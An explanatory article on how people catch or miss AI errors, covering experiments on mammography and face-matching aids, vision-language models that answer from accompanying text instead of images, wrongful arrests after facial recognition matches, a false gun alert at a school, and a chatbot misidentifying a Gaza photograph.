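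The experiment can't rule out a modest effect, because its margin of error allows for a difference of roughly three cents, as large as the drop from one error to three. Errors on easy diagrams also made people expect AI to be less useful to them. Anthis and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which people judged a model less accurate after it failed on easy tasks. Implausible errors therefore seem to lower people's opinion of a tool more reliably than they change whether people use it.

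One reason may be that participants could easily learn where the tool failed. A tool that fails only on simple diagrams is strange but predictable, so people can work around it. Anthis and colleagues propose testing errors with less obvious patterns, which would be closer to what happens when a radiologist sees an occasional false mark and can't tell what caused it.

### Catching an error in the first place

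Whether users forgive an error affects how closely they look at the next image, but the harm from the current error depends on whether they detect it. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) reports five online experiments that measured detection. Participants had to decide whether a picture with a cloudy background contained a T among similar L-shaped letters. In the first experiment, they had no help and found about 74% of the Ts. In the others, a simulated model drew a blue box around the supposed T, and participants knew that the model could be wrong.

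When the model left a T unmarked, people in the second experiment were less likely to find it than people who had no help. The British screeners made the same kind of error on unmarked cancers. Matzen and colleagues recruited people with a better record of careful work for the second experiment than for the first, so the difference between the groups probably does not explain the result.

A box around an L was much easier to catch, because participants only had to examine one letter. They almost always caught this error when the model was right half the time. They caught significantly fewer when it was right 95% of the time, although each participant saw only two such errors. In the third experiment, with 587 people and models that were right 70% to 90% of the time, a similar decline could have been due to chance. If the effect is real, people miss even an obvious error more often when the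 model is very accurate, because they stop looking inside the box.

People who overestimated the model's accuracy also caught fewer of its errors. Among those who used the model that was right half the time, people who overestimated its accuracy answered correctly on 67.0% of the pictures it got wrong, compared with 85.0% for people who estimated its accuracy correctly. But they gave their estimates at the end, so missing the errors may have led them to overestimate the model, like the user in the worked example who counts only the errors they find.

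These experiments varied how much searching it took to find an error, but not how convincing the error looked, since a T is easy to tell from an L on close inspection. The evidence on convincing errors is less direct. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, people were worse at judging labels on dog breeds, where a wrong label often names a similar-looking dog, than on everyday images. Radiologists followed more than a third of the mammogram ratings that researchers had shifted by one category, but without larger shifts for comparison, it is unclear how much the small size of the error contributed. Lookalike face matches are similarly hard to judge, because even a careful comparison may favour the wrong person.

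A clean test would use the same images for every reader and vary only the AI's wrong answer. For the chest X-ray with the nipple shadow, some readers would be told "nodule" and others "broken rib", and the researchers would count how many rejected each answer. They could then reveal the error and measure readers' trust in the AI before showing the next X-ray. This single experiment would measure separately how often readers catch an error and how readily they forgive it.

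### What current models get wrong

Current models fail on pictures that people find easy as well as on hard ones, so forgiving an error because it looks plausible can mislead people. Forgiving it would be reasonable if a model struggled with the same images as people do. A model that calls a cat a dog has at least recognised a small furry animal, which would then be some reason to trust it on clearer photographs.

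*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions, some with images, that were chosen to be easy for people. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer correctly and consistently across repeated attempts and close variants of a question.

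Small error rates add up over several questions. If a model has an independent 97% chance of answering each of four questions correctly, it will get all four right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). Someone who asks a question once has no way of knowing that the model might have answered differently on another attempt.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning before the answer helped much less with these errors than with errors on text and symbols. This makes sense if the model misreads the picture at the start, since the rest of its reasoning builds on the misreading.

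To someone who hasn't counted the mugs, "five" looks as reasonable as "four". Anyone who counts them will discover a miscount, so it isn't a plausible error in the strict sense. But a user who has seen 97 right answers out of 100 has little reason to count, much like the participants who stopped looking inside the box.

Models do far worse on some other visual questions. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on intuitive visual reasoning. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, while people scored 93.1%.

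Models often misjudge depth in images. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested leading models on interactive visual puzzles and traced 57.1% of their failures to misreading the screen. Misjudged depth was the largest cause for every model, at 34% to 46% of its failures. Seeing the result of an action often did not help the models, because they misread that too.

Some errors about depth could also deceive a person who only glances at the picture. *CueClash* (2026) found that leading models' judgements about objects in three dimensions tend to follow the objects' arrangement in the flat image. The effect was strongest for questions that compare the sizes of objects at different distances or depend on what is hidden behind another object. In a photograph, for example, a distant bin can take up less space than a nearby box that would easily fit inside it. The picture would then seem to support a model's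 wrong answer that the box won't fit.

Models give users little warning about which visual questions they are likely to get wrong. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) asked models to predict their accuracy on various kinds of visual question after seeing two examples of each. The average prediction was about 84% whether the model had answered both, one or neither of the examples correctly. In the main test, the predictions identified the harder of two kinds of question in only 52% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

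The way people phrase a question can remove any remaining warning that the answer may be wrong. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) gave five models 50 difficult scans and told them to reply with one specific diagnosis and no statement of uncertainty. GPT-5 scored highest of the models, at 30%, while radiologists scored 83%. Newer models have since replaced all five, but this format would hide any model's errors, because right and wrong diagnoses would both appear as a single confident line.

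### Answers that come from the text

Medical images usually come with text, such as the reason for the scan or an earlier report. A vision-language model can answer a question about the image from this text, with little or no use of the image. This happens because the model processes both together, converting the image into tokens, the units it also uses for words. MedGemma, an openly available medical model, uses 256 tokens for an X-ray. The model then produces a likely reply to everything it has received. If the report mentions fluid around the lungs, "yes" is a likely reply to "Is there fluid?", whatever the X-ray shows.

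In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 1,000 chest X-rays, half of them normal. The models had to say whether each X-ray was abnormal. The researchers sometimes removed the X-ray or the accompanying text, or swapped either one for that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis.

| What the model received | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
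|---|---|---|
| X-ray with its own text | 83% | 83% |
| Text only | 83% | 83% |
| X-ray only | 67% | 68% |
| X-ray with text from an opposite case | 18% | 17% |
| Text with an X-ray from an opposite case | 82% | 82% |

In the last row, an answer counts as right if it matches the diagnosis that goes with the text. Changing the X-ray to one with the opposite diagnosis therefore made almost no difference, while changing the text reversed most answers. With only two possible answers, an accuracy of 18% means GPT-5's answer matched the wrong patient's text 82% of the time. An instruction to prioritize the image did not meaningfully change the results.

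The comparison somewhat favours the text, because the diagnoses used for scoring came from radiology reports. Following a report is also often sensible, since a radiologist who looked at the image wrote it. But a doctor who asks the model for a second opinion on the X-ray may just get the report's conclusion back. If the report is wrong, the doctor then has what look like two independent sources for the same mistake.

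In *Modalens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) measured how much MedGemma's answers depended on the image. They asked 14 yes-or-no questions about each of 3,199 chest X-rays, then replaced the X-ray with another, usually of the same patient, and asked again. The swap changed 20.94% of the answers when MedGemma had no report, but only 4.26% when it had the original report.

Most answers should not have changed, because the two X-rays often showed the same findings. According to the reports, the correct answer differed in about 21% of the comparisons. In a version of the test with slightly different wording, the model changed its answer in only 4.3% of those cases when it had a report. Its changes without a report were not necessarily improvements, since for some findings it answered "yes" to nearly every X-ray. Warning the model that the report might be wrong or might not describe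 the image made no clear difference.

A user cannot tell from the answer whether a "yes" came from the report or the X-ray. The model's internal scores changed with the image more often than its answers did. In the version with different wording, changing the X-ray while keeping the report shifted the odds between "yes" and "no" by a factor of more than 1.6 in 32.2% of comparisons, but reversed the answer in only 4.7%. Showing those odds as a confidence figure would not solve the problem, because the user would have no second figure to compare it with. To find out whether the image mattered, the user would have to ask again without the report or with a different X-ray.

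When a model is asked to describe what it sees, a detailed description that fits the diagnosis does not prove that the model used the image. Restrepo and colleagues cite research in which leading models received medical questions without any image, described a believable one anyway, and still scored well.

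## Face matches, gun alerts and photo checks outside the laboratory

Face search software returns the most similar faces it can find, so a wrong match usually resembles the right person. In June 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union, a US civil rights group, reported in *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) that US police were known to have wrongly arrested 15 people after such matches. Police could have cleared several of them by calling an employer or checking a bank statement.

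### Why the top result can be an innocent lookalike

A passport gate makes a one-to-one comparison, between a traveller's face and the photograph in one passport. Police looking for an unknown person make a one-to-many search, which compares one picture with every face in a database. The ACLU describes the steps in its *First Amended Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit on behalf of Robert Dillon, one of the 15:

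1. An operator enters a picture of the unknown person, called the probe image. It is often a still from a surveillance camera.
2. The software finds the face and converts it into a template, a set of numbers that represents its features.
3. It compares this template with every template in the database and gives each pair a similarity score.
4. It returns a list of the highest-scoring faces, which can run to dozens or even hundreds.

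None of these steps shows whether the culprit is in the database. Suppose the culprit's own mugshot would score 91 and the three most similar strangers would score 88, 84 and 79. If the mugshot is missing, the stranger who scored 88 comes first instead of the culprit, and the screen looks much the same. A larger database makes a close lookalike more likely, and the database Florida police used for Dillon held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, including driving licence photographs.

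A similarity score isn't the chance of a correct match, partly because the culprit may not be in the database. Imagine 1,000 searches in which the top result always scores about 93. The culprit is in the database in 600 of them, and the software ranks the culprit first in 450 of those. The "93 percent match" is then right only 45% of the time.

### Why a line-up may only repeat the mistake

Police usually check a face match by comparing the two faces themselves or by showing a witness a photo line-up, in which the suspect's picture appears among pictures of people known to be innocent. Both checks are reasonable when the suspect was found another way, such as through a fingerprint, but they are much weaker after a face search, because the software has already selected that person for looking like the culprit.

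The other pictures in the line-up make this worse, because officers choose them to resemble the suspect, not the culprit, whom they have not identified. An innocent person found by a face search will usually look more like the culprit than anyone else in the line-up. A witness who picks that person is responding to the same resemblance that produced the software's match. According to the ACLU's complaint, in more than half of the 15 known cases police used a line-up and the witness picked the wrong person.

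Some invented figures show how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose witnesses at an ordinary line-up pick a guilty suspect 75% of the time and an innocent one 10% of the time. A pick then multiplies the odds of guilt by 7.5 (0.75/0.10), which raises a 50% chance of guilt to 88%. If witnesses pick an innocent lookalike 60% of the time, a pick multiplies the odds by only 1.25 (0.75/0.60), which raises a 50% chance to 56%. An officer who doesn't know about the difference will put the chance of guilt at 88% when it is 56%.

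Police can also steer an unsure witness. *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit*, from Biometric Update, describes how police in St Louis found Christopher Gatlin through a face recognition search on a blurry image of a man in a hood and a medical mask. The victim had a brain injury and had repeatedly said he could not remember his attackers. Body camera footage showed the victim leaning toward another man's picture. An officer then encouraged him to think about complexion and clothing, and he settled on Gatlin. Gatlin spent about 17 months in jail before a judge threw out the identification.

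A good check on a face match uses evidence that the search did not use. The Volokh Conspiracy's *OK to Use Evidence Indirectly Obtained Using Facial Recognition Software* (2020) describes a New York burglary case in which a detective received a possible match with a warning that it was only a lead. The suspect's police file contained photographs of distinctive tattoos on his forearms. The detective went back to the video, where the burglar's tattoos were visible, and recognised him. The software had compared only faces, so the tattoos were separate evidence, and an innocent lookalike would have been very unlikely to have the same ones.

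### What experiments found about checking face matches

People are poor at comparing unfamiliar faces even without misleading advice. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) showed people a face and a list of similar faces that software had found in a large collection of passport photographs. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, though specialist facial examiners outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points. Practice alone had apparently not helped the officers, perhaps because they seldom learn which of their decisions were wrong.

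In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020), 376 volunteers rated how likely it was that two pictures showed the same person. Some first saw a label giving someone else's decision, and their ratings shifted toward it whether they thought it came from a computer or a person. But they were as good at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones as people who saw no label. They apparently looked just as carefully but needed less resemblance to call a pair a match. Telling officers to look harder would not remove this form of anchoring.

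*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent results, from three online experiments. Participants saw pairs of male faces and decided whether each pair showed one person or two. A real face-matching program judged about 93% of the pairs correctly, and participants saw its verdict on most pairs.

In the first experiment, 94 people judged 192 pairs. They did better with the program's help than without it when the researchers claimed an accuracy of 95% or gave no figure. Participants scored 19.3% higher when the program was right than when it was wrong, and when it was wrong they did worse than the average for people without help. As in the German-led mammography experiment, part of this gap may come from harder images, since only 14 pairs had wrong verdicts. Telling participants that the program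 was 95% or 70% accurate did not clearly change how they handled its errors.

In the second experiment, non-matching pairs were rare, as they are at a border, where few travellers carry someone else's passport. The 78 participants were no less accurate overall, but they became more inclined to answer "match". An officer who has seen many matching pairs could develop the same tendency.

In the third experiment, 75 people sometimes saw a similarity percentage next to the program's verdict. The percentage improved performance by only 1.13% overall, all of it on pairs the program got right. When the program was wrong, the percentage did not help people reject its verdict and may have made them slightly worse at doing so. It also made people more certain of their answers. Kokje and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which participants saw the score without a verdict and seemed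 to weigh it more carefully. A police report that gives a name and "93 percent" resembles the less helpful display, which showed both a verdict and a score.

The program's wrong verdicts mostly had scores close to the cutoff between "match" and "mismatch". Kokje and colleagues suggest sending people only pairs with such borderline scores. On average, people with the program's help did no better than the program alone, although some individuals did.

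These participants were ordinary people with nothing at stake, looking at clear frontal photos. Police have more reason to be careful, but they often work with far worse images. Police can also investigate, which these participants could not.

### Three arrests and the evidence nobody checked

Police arrested Robert Dillon in August 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, in November 2023. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) recounts that an officer had used a phone to photograph security footage playing on a screen. The sheriff's office in nearby Jacksonville ran a facial recognition search on those grainy pictures and reported a 93% match.

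Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. The suspect had been collecting an order placed in advance, so McDonald's probably had a name and a payment record, but Dillon's lawyers allege that the police never asked for either. The police also did not look for footage of earlier visits or seek the location of Dillon's phone. They searched licence plate records, which showed no sign of his vehicles in the area, and a manager had told them that the suspect was a regular customer. According to the lawsuit, the officer left both facts out of the application for an arrest warrant. The application included a line-up identification by a restaurant employee who had not seen the crime. Prosecutors dropped the charges after his lawyer showed that Dillon had been at work.

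No court has ruled on these allegations. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, has said he would throw an officer out of his office for offering a face match as sufficient grounds for an arrest.

The same sheriff's office had Jalil Richardson arrested after its software rated him an "85 percent match" for a man selling a stolen car in Jacksonville in April 2025. Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and time cards showed that he was at work during the sale. A call to his employer before the arrest would presumably have uncovered them. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* reports that he spent 33 days in custody in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville, and lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children. The sheriff's office replied that it was wrong to assume that facial recognition was the deciding factor. The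 only other investigative step Reason could identify was showing a photo line-up to the witness and the witness's brother.

Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, spent about five months in custody in 2025 for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she said she had never visited. Police had matched her by facial recognition to surveillance footage of a woman using a fake military ID. According to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*, the officer in charge seems to have checked the match only against her driving licence photograph and social media accounts. Her own lawyer eventually requested her bank records, which showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud.

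Fargo's police chief pointed out that prosecutors had reviewed the case and found enough evidence to charge her. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* summarises the answer that the city and its detective filed to her lawsuit. They deny relying on the match alone and say investigators also used other methods. The city concedes that its police had no written policy or in-house training on facial recognition.

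The police replies are partly persuasive, because in each case someone took further steps after the software returned a name. But the steps that are publicly known mostly consisted of looking at the same face again.

Other evidence does not help if an officer explains it away. In September 2023, the face recognition system at a casino in Reno, Nevada, reported a "100 percent" match between a visitor, Jason Killinger, and a man the casino had banned. Killinger was carrying several identity documents, including an official driving licence with his photograph and a name different from the banned man's. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the officer suspected Killinger of conspiring with someone at the state licensing department. The officer arrested him on a supervisor's instructions to identify him by his fingerprints.

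The blind Twitter user who imagined an elderly skateboarder reasoned the same way, keeping the machine's answer and inventing a story to fit it. The officer later testified that the arrest should never have happened. The casino's alerts were also too unreliable to justify such confidence. Its security director put the share of false alerts at about 10%, while a former guard put it closer to 50%, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*.

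These cases fit the view that people skip checks because checking takes effort. But in the inequality for when a check is worthwhile, the person checking is implicitly also the one who bears the loss from a mistake. When a detective skips a phone call, most of the loss falls on the person in jail. A call to Richardson's employer would have taken little effort and almost certainly revealed the error, so it was well worth making overall, though not necessarily for the detective.

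### The Kentucky ruling

On November 6, 2026, S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested over a fraudulent cheque. *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an article in the Argentine legal newspaper Diario Judicial, reports Osorio's allegations. He alleges that a detective in the town of Florence ran a clear image of the man who had tried to cash the cheque through face-matching software, which linked it to Osorio's mugshot and to a Facebook profile in another name. He also alleges that he shared little with the suspect beyond being a Black man with facial hair, and that they differed in head shape, haircut, features and complexion.

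The detective swore that he had found the mugshot using "investigative tools" and that the two men matched. He did not mention facial recognition. Police arrested Osorio in January 2025, and he spent about two weeks in custody. Prosecutors dropped the case in May, after he proved he had been at work in Nebraska.

A careful look at the two pictures would apparently have revealed this error, unlike the nipple shadow or a good lookalike. The detective may have looked and seen what he expected, or hardly looked at all.

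Meredith held that the US Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). He compared unquestioning trust in the software to consulting a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers to questions, though he acknowledged that the software was probably more reliable. US police officers are usually immune from such lawsuits unless they violate a clearly established right. The detective argued that no earlier case had established this one, but Meredith thought any reasonable officer would have known better.

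The detective denies wrongdoing. At this stage the judge had to assume Osorio's account was true, so the detective could still win immunity once both sides produce evidence.

The ruling may not help people whom a witness also picked from a line-up. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. They had run gas station footage through facial recognition and put her picture in a line-up, and the victim chose her. Ed White of the Associated Press reported in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* that a judge called the arrest troubling but dismissed her lawsuit in August 2025, because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked sufficient grounds. Osorio's case apparently involved no line-up. The line-up therefore seems to have protected the Detroit officer legally, even though it may have added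 little evidence against Woodruff. Detroit police have since stopped making arrests based only on a face match followed by a line-up.

### Why 15 arrests do not give an error rate

The ACLU lists fifteen wrongful arrests from face matches. Nobody has a national total of US arrests made from face matches, so it is unknown whether those fifteen are a large share, as they would be of 100 arrests, or a tiny one, as they would be of 100,000. The list also omits searches that led nowhere and matches that led to the right person, so it doesn't show how often police follow a wrong match or how often they reject one.

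The 15 are also only the cases that became public, and some took years to do so. According to the ACLU's complaint, police arrested Gatlin in August 2021, but the public learned of the mistake in January 2025. Another case, from June 2021, emerged in April 2026. If police refer only to "investigative tools", as the detective in Kentucky did, an arrested person may never learn that software supplied the name. Courts can also order the records of a wrongful arrest erased. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, reported on a man she calls only "Nick", whose case in Jacksonville a judge had ordered expunged.

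Police files chosen without knowing who was innocent are a better starting point. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* describes the Washington Post's attempt to assemble a set. The Post's reporters found 75 departments that used facial recognition. Forty supplied records of cases that had led to arrests, and 23 of those gave enough detail to judge. Fifteen of the 23 had arrested people with no independent evidence linking them to the crime.

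This suggests that more than a few officers skipped the check. The figure isn't an error rate, because many people arrested without independent evidence may have been guilty, and a department counts among the 15 whether it made one such arrest or a hundred.

### Eight wrong alerts in Western Australia

From June to October 2026, police in Western Australia parked vans with cameras in public places, compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and published totals for the scans and alerts. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* cites an interim update showing that the cameras had scanned more than 905,000 faces and produced 209 alerts, eight of them wrong.

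share of faces that produced a wrong alert = 8 / 905,000 = 0.0009%

share of alerts that were wrong = 8 / 209 = 3.8%

Both figures are correct. The first is the chance that a passer-by sets off a false alarm. It is tiny because hardly anyone in the crowd is on the watchlist, so the software is right about almost every face if it simply raises no alert. An officer who has just received an alert needs the second figure, which means that about 1 alert in 26 identifies the wrong person.

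Other police forces' totals show how much the second figure can vary. The Cardiff figures come from ZDNet's *Facial recognition system had 7 percent hit rate*, the Essex figures from Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers*, and the final Australian figures from Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results*.

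| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Wrong per face | Wrong per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff, football final, 2017 | not given | 2,470 | 2,297 | unknown | 93% |
| Essex, 38 deployments to early 2025 | 383,356 | 61 | 1 | 0.0003% | 1.6% |
| Western Australia, interim | 905,000 | 209 | 8 | 0.0009% | 3.8% |
| Western Australia, final | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |

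South Wales Police blamed the Cardiff result on poor images, an old algorithm and inexperience. The size of the watchlist probably mattered too. Theirs held half a million custody images, while the Australian one covered about 4,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*. Each face has a chance of a false match with every entry on the list:

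expected false matches per face = entries on the list × chance of a false match per comparison

The interim Australian figures give one wrong alert per 113,000 faces, or about one false match in 450 million comparisons. Florida's database of 38.5 million images is more than 9,600 times as large as the Australian watchlist. At the same error rate per comparison, about one in 12 searches of Florida's database would produce a false match. The real rate is probably much higher, since police often search with blurry images and the software may return its nearest faces even when none is close.

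The Australian figures also show that people can catch a wrong match. Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad* (2026) reports that none of the nine wrong alerts led to an arrest, because officers asked each person questions. Under police rules, an alert alone could not justify an arrest. The officers also had an easier task than the detectives in Florida. A watchlist entry comes with a name that an officer can compare with the documents of the person standing there, while a detective searching for an unknown culprit has no name to compare.

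Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia objects that the real error rate will remain unknown until the 122 people arrested during the trial have gone to court. But a court decides whether someone committed an offence, and an acquitted person may still have been the person on the watchlist. His objection is more useful as a reminder that police themselves decided which alerts to count as wrong. The figures also leave out people on the watchlist who walked past without setting off an alert.

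### The crisp bag at Kenwood High School

On October 20, 2025, armed police handcuffed and searched Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, outside Kenwood High School near Baltimore after a security system mistook his empty crisp bag for a gun. The system, made by Omnilert, analyses footage from school cameras. Allen said he had been holding the bag with both hands and one finger out, and that officers later showed him the picture that had set off the alert.

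Two groups reviewed that picture before the police arrived and reached opposite conclusions. Omnilert told BBC News that its own review team had verified the image as an apparent firearm and passed it to the school district's safety team. The safety team decided there was no gun and cancelled the alert, as the principal, Kate Smith, explained in a letter to families. But Smith had not realised the alert had been cancelled, and she reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local station for support.

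Omnilert's reviewers accepted a plausible error, possibly because someone who fears a shooting would rather raise a false alarm than miss a gun. The second check caught it, so this failure differs from the Florida arrests. Police came because the principal received the alarm but not the correction, a problem that better heatmaps or confidence figures would not have fixed. Omnilert said its process had functioned as intended, which is a fair description of its own part, but the student still faced the police response.

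### Asking a chatbot whether a photograph is genuine

People who doubt a news photograph on social media can now ask a chatbot about it. In August 2025, the news agency Agence France-Presse reported that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, had misidentified one of the agency's photographs. The picture showed Mariam Dawwas, a severely undernourished nine-year-old, in her mother's arms in Gaza City that month, but Grok identified it as a picture of a girl in Yemen in 2018. Some users then accused a French member of parliament who had posted the photograph of spreading disinformation. When users challenged Grok's answer, it eventually replied that it had been wrong, but it gave the same wrong answer again the next day.

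The error resembles a face search of a database that doesn't include the culprit. The photograph was only days old, so it was probably missing from the model's training data, while well-known pictures of starving children in Yemen were probably included. A chatbot that names the closest picture it has learned will give a specific, believable wrong answer. Users can't detect the mistake from the photograph alone, because little in it distinguishes one place from the other.

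In 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested seven chatbots on ten press photographs, and none could reliably identify where the pictures came from. Newer models have replaced those chatbots and may do better, especially if they search the web.

Asking the same chatbot again is a poor check, as Grok's repeated answer shows. A reverse image search is better because it can find dated copies. A copy published in 2018 would have proved that the photograph was old. Finding no earlier copy is weaker evidence that a photograph is recent, but the photographer's original file or the agency's caption can establish when it was taken.

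There seems to be no good measure of how many people believe a chatbot's reply about a photograph. The accusations against the French politician show that some do, but people who doubted the reply, or checked it and moved on, would have left little trace. As with the wrongful arrests, the rate of failure can't be calculated from the visible failures alone.

A related experiment suggests that people with more positive attitudes to AI may be most at risk. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or made by AI. Half were real. Each face came with guidance, supposedly from either people or an AI, that was right only half of the time. Among participants who thought the guidance came from an AI, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from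 synthetic ones. Trust in other people made no such difference among those who thought it came from people.

Pearson and colleagues suggest that AI advice may bias people in a way that human advice does not. That is possible, but the two groups answered different questionnaires, one about AI and one about people. The researchers also could not assign attitudes at random, and people who like AI may find synthetic faces more convincing even without advice. A stronger test would give everyone both questionnaires and include a group that judged the faces without advice.

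## Whether laboratory results carry over to clinics

Laboratory experiments probably exaggerate the total harm from following wrong AI answers, because AI usually makes far fewer errors in clinics than in experiments designed to study errors. But doctors may be less likely to catch an error in a clinic than in an experiment, and nobody has measured how often they catch errors in ordinary practice.

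### Why experiments might exaggerate

Researchers need AI errors to study overreliance, so they include many in their experiments. The AI was wrong on 30% of the later mammograms in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, and on 47% of those in the experiment by Taib and colleagues.

Test sets also contain far more disease than doctors normally see. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the rate in North American breast screening at three or four cancers per 1,000 women, whereas half the women in the set used by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had cancer. Other radiologists had originally read the same mammograms in ordinary screening, which allows a comparison:

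| Reading | Cancers caught | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Experiment without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Experiment with AI | 75% | 86% |

The experimental setting seems to have changed the results more than the AI did. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised that cancer was common in the set and became more suspicious. The AI's threshold, meant for ordinary screening, partly offset this suspicion, but the radiologists still caught more cancers than the original readers had.

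Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish this shift in threshold, which trades one kind of error for another, from following the AI into errors of every kind. Radiologists in ordinary screening already use a threshold close to the software's, so their threshold should shift less. An experiment that counts every cancer readers find without AI but miss with it as overreliance will therefore overstate the problem.

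Participants also know that no patient depends on their answers, though this may matter less than critics suppose. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists diagnose old chest X-rays. These radiologists were about as accurate as those who had diagnosed the same patients in practice, and a chance at a $120 accuracy bonus did not significantly change the results. But a bonus is a poor substitute for responsibility for a patient or the risk of a lawsuit, and either could change how willing a doctor is to overrule the software.

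Long runs of similar tasks might make people complacent. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023) had 47 people work out professions from 50 short biographies, with help from an AI that was wrong on one in every five. When people did all 50 in one sitting, the share who accepted the wrong answers rose by about 1.5 percentage points with each block of five, and the time they spent on each biography kept falling.

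Zhang and colleagues tested whether tiredness was the cause by having some participants do the task in ten short sessions at least an hour apart. These participants were no less likely to accept wrong answers. Some found so many sessions annoying, so the breaks may not have kept them fresh. Or people may come to trust an AI more the longer they use it, in which case the same thing would happen in clinics.

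Many experiments don't test experts on their own kind of work. Ziadeh and Knoche surveyed studies of AI help with data analysis, most of them not about medical images. Of the 24 tasks with systems other than chatbots, 15 had neither the intended users nor a realistic context. According to the survey, experts can often decide from the raw data, so they depend less on explanations of individual recommendations. This might weaken automation bias among experts on familiar tasks, but results in the surveyed studies conflict on whether experts show it. The radiologists who followed wrong advice on mammograms were doing a familiar task.

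### Why rare errors may be harder to catch

People tend to miss things they seldom see. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe secretly added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 breast radiologists at an American hospital. They spread the cases over nine months so that only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 added cancers (30%). Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours and missed 12% of the cancers on average. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

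The clinic and the laboratory also differed in ways other than the number of cancers. Evans and colleagues think motivation is unlikely to explain the additional missed cancers, since radiologists should care more about apparently real patients. They also cite laboratory work by Gur and colleagues in which the frequency of disease did not affect how well radiologists could separate diseased from healthy cases. But the frequency may have affected how readily they called a case suspicious, which would be enough to make them miss more cancers.

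These radiologists were looking for rare cancers, not rare AI errors, but the two overlap when the AI misses a cancer. If 4 women in 1,000 have cancer and the AI misses a fifth of those cancers, a radiologist would encounter one of these missed cancers in every 1,250 mammograms. The readers in the British experiment encountered 14 in 60. A long run of correct answers could also make people stop checking, as the letter-search experiments by Matzen and colleagues suggested.

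However, rare disease also gives AI more opportunity to help. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports that many attempts to stop people missing rare targets have failed, but that correct computer marks reduce misses. Kunar (2022) points out in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* that wrong marks do harm. Clinicians could therefore benefit more from right answers than people in a laboratory do, but be worse at detecting wrong ones.

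### An illustrative estimate of the harm

A simple formula separates how often the AI is wrong from how people respond when it is:

right answers lost per 1,000 cases = 1,000 × AI error rate × chance the reader alone would be right × share who follow the AI

The last two inputs apply only to cases the AI gets wrong, and the last only to readers who would otherwise have been right. The estimates below are illustrative and assume that readers alone would be right on 70% of the AI's errors. The 36% figure for the share who follow the AI comes from the mammography experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, in which radiologists who saw no heatmaps followed about that share of the altered recommendations.

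| AI error rate | Reader alone right | Share who follow | Right answers lost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 36% | 76 |
| 5% | 70% | 36% | 13 |
| 5% | 70% | 72% | 25 |
| 5% | 70% | 100% | 35 |

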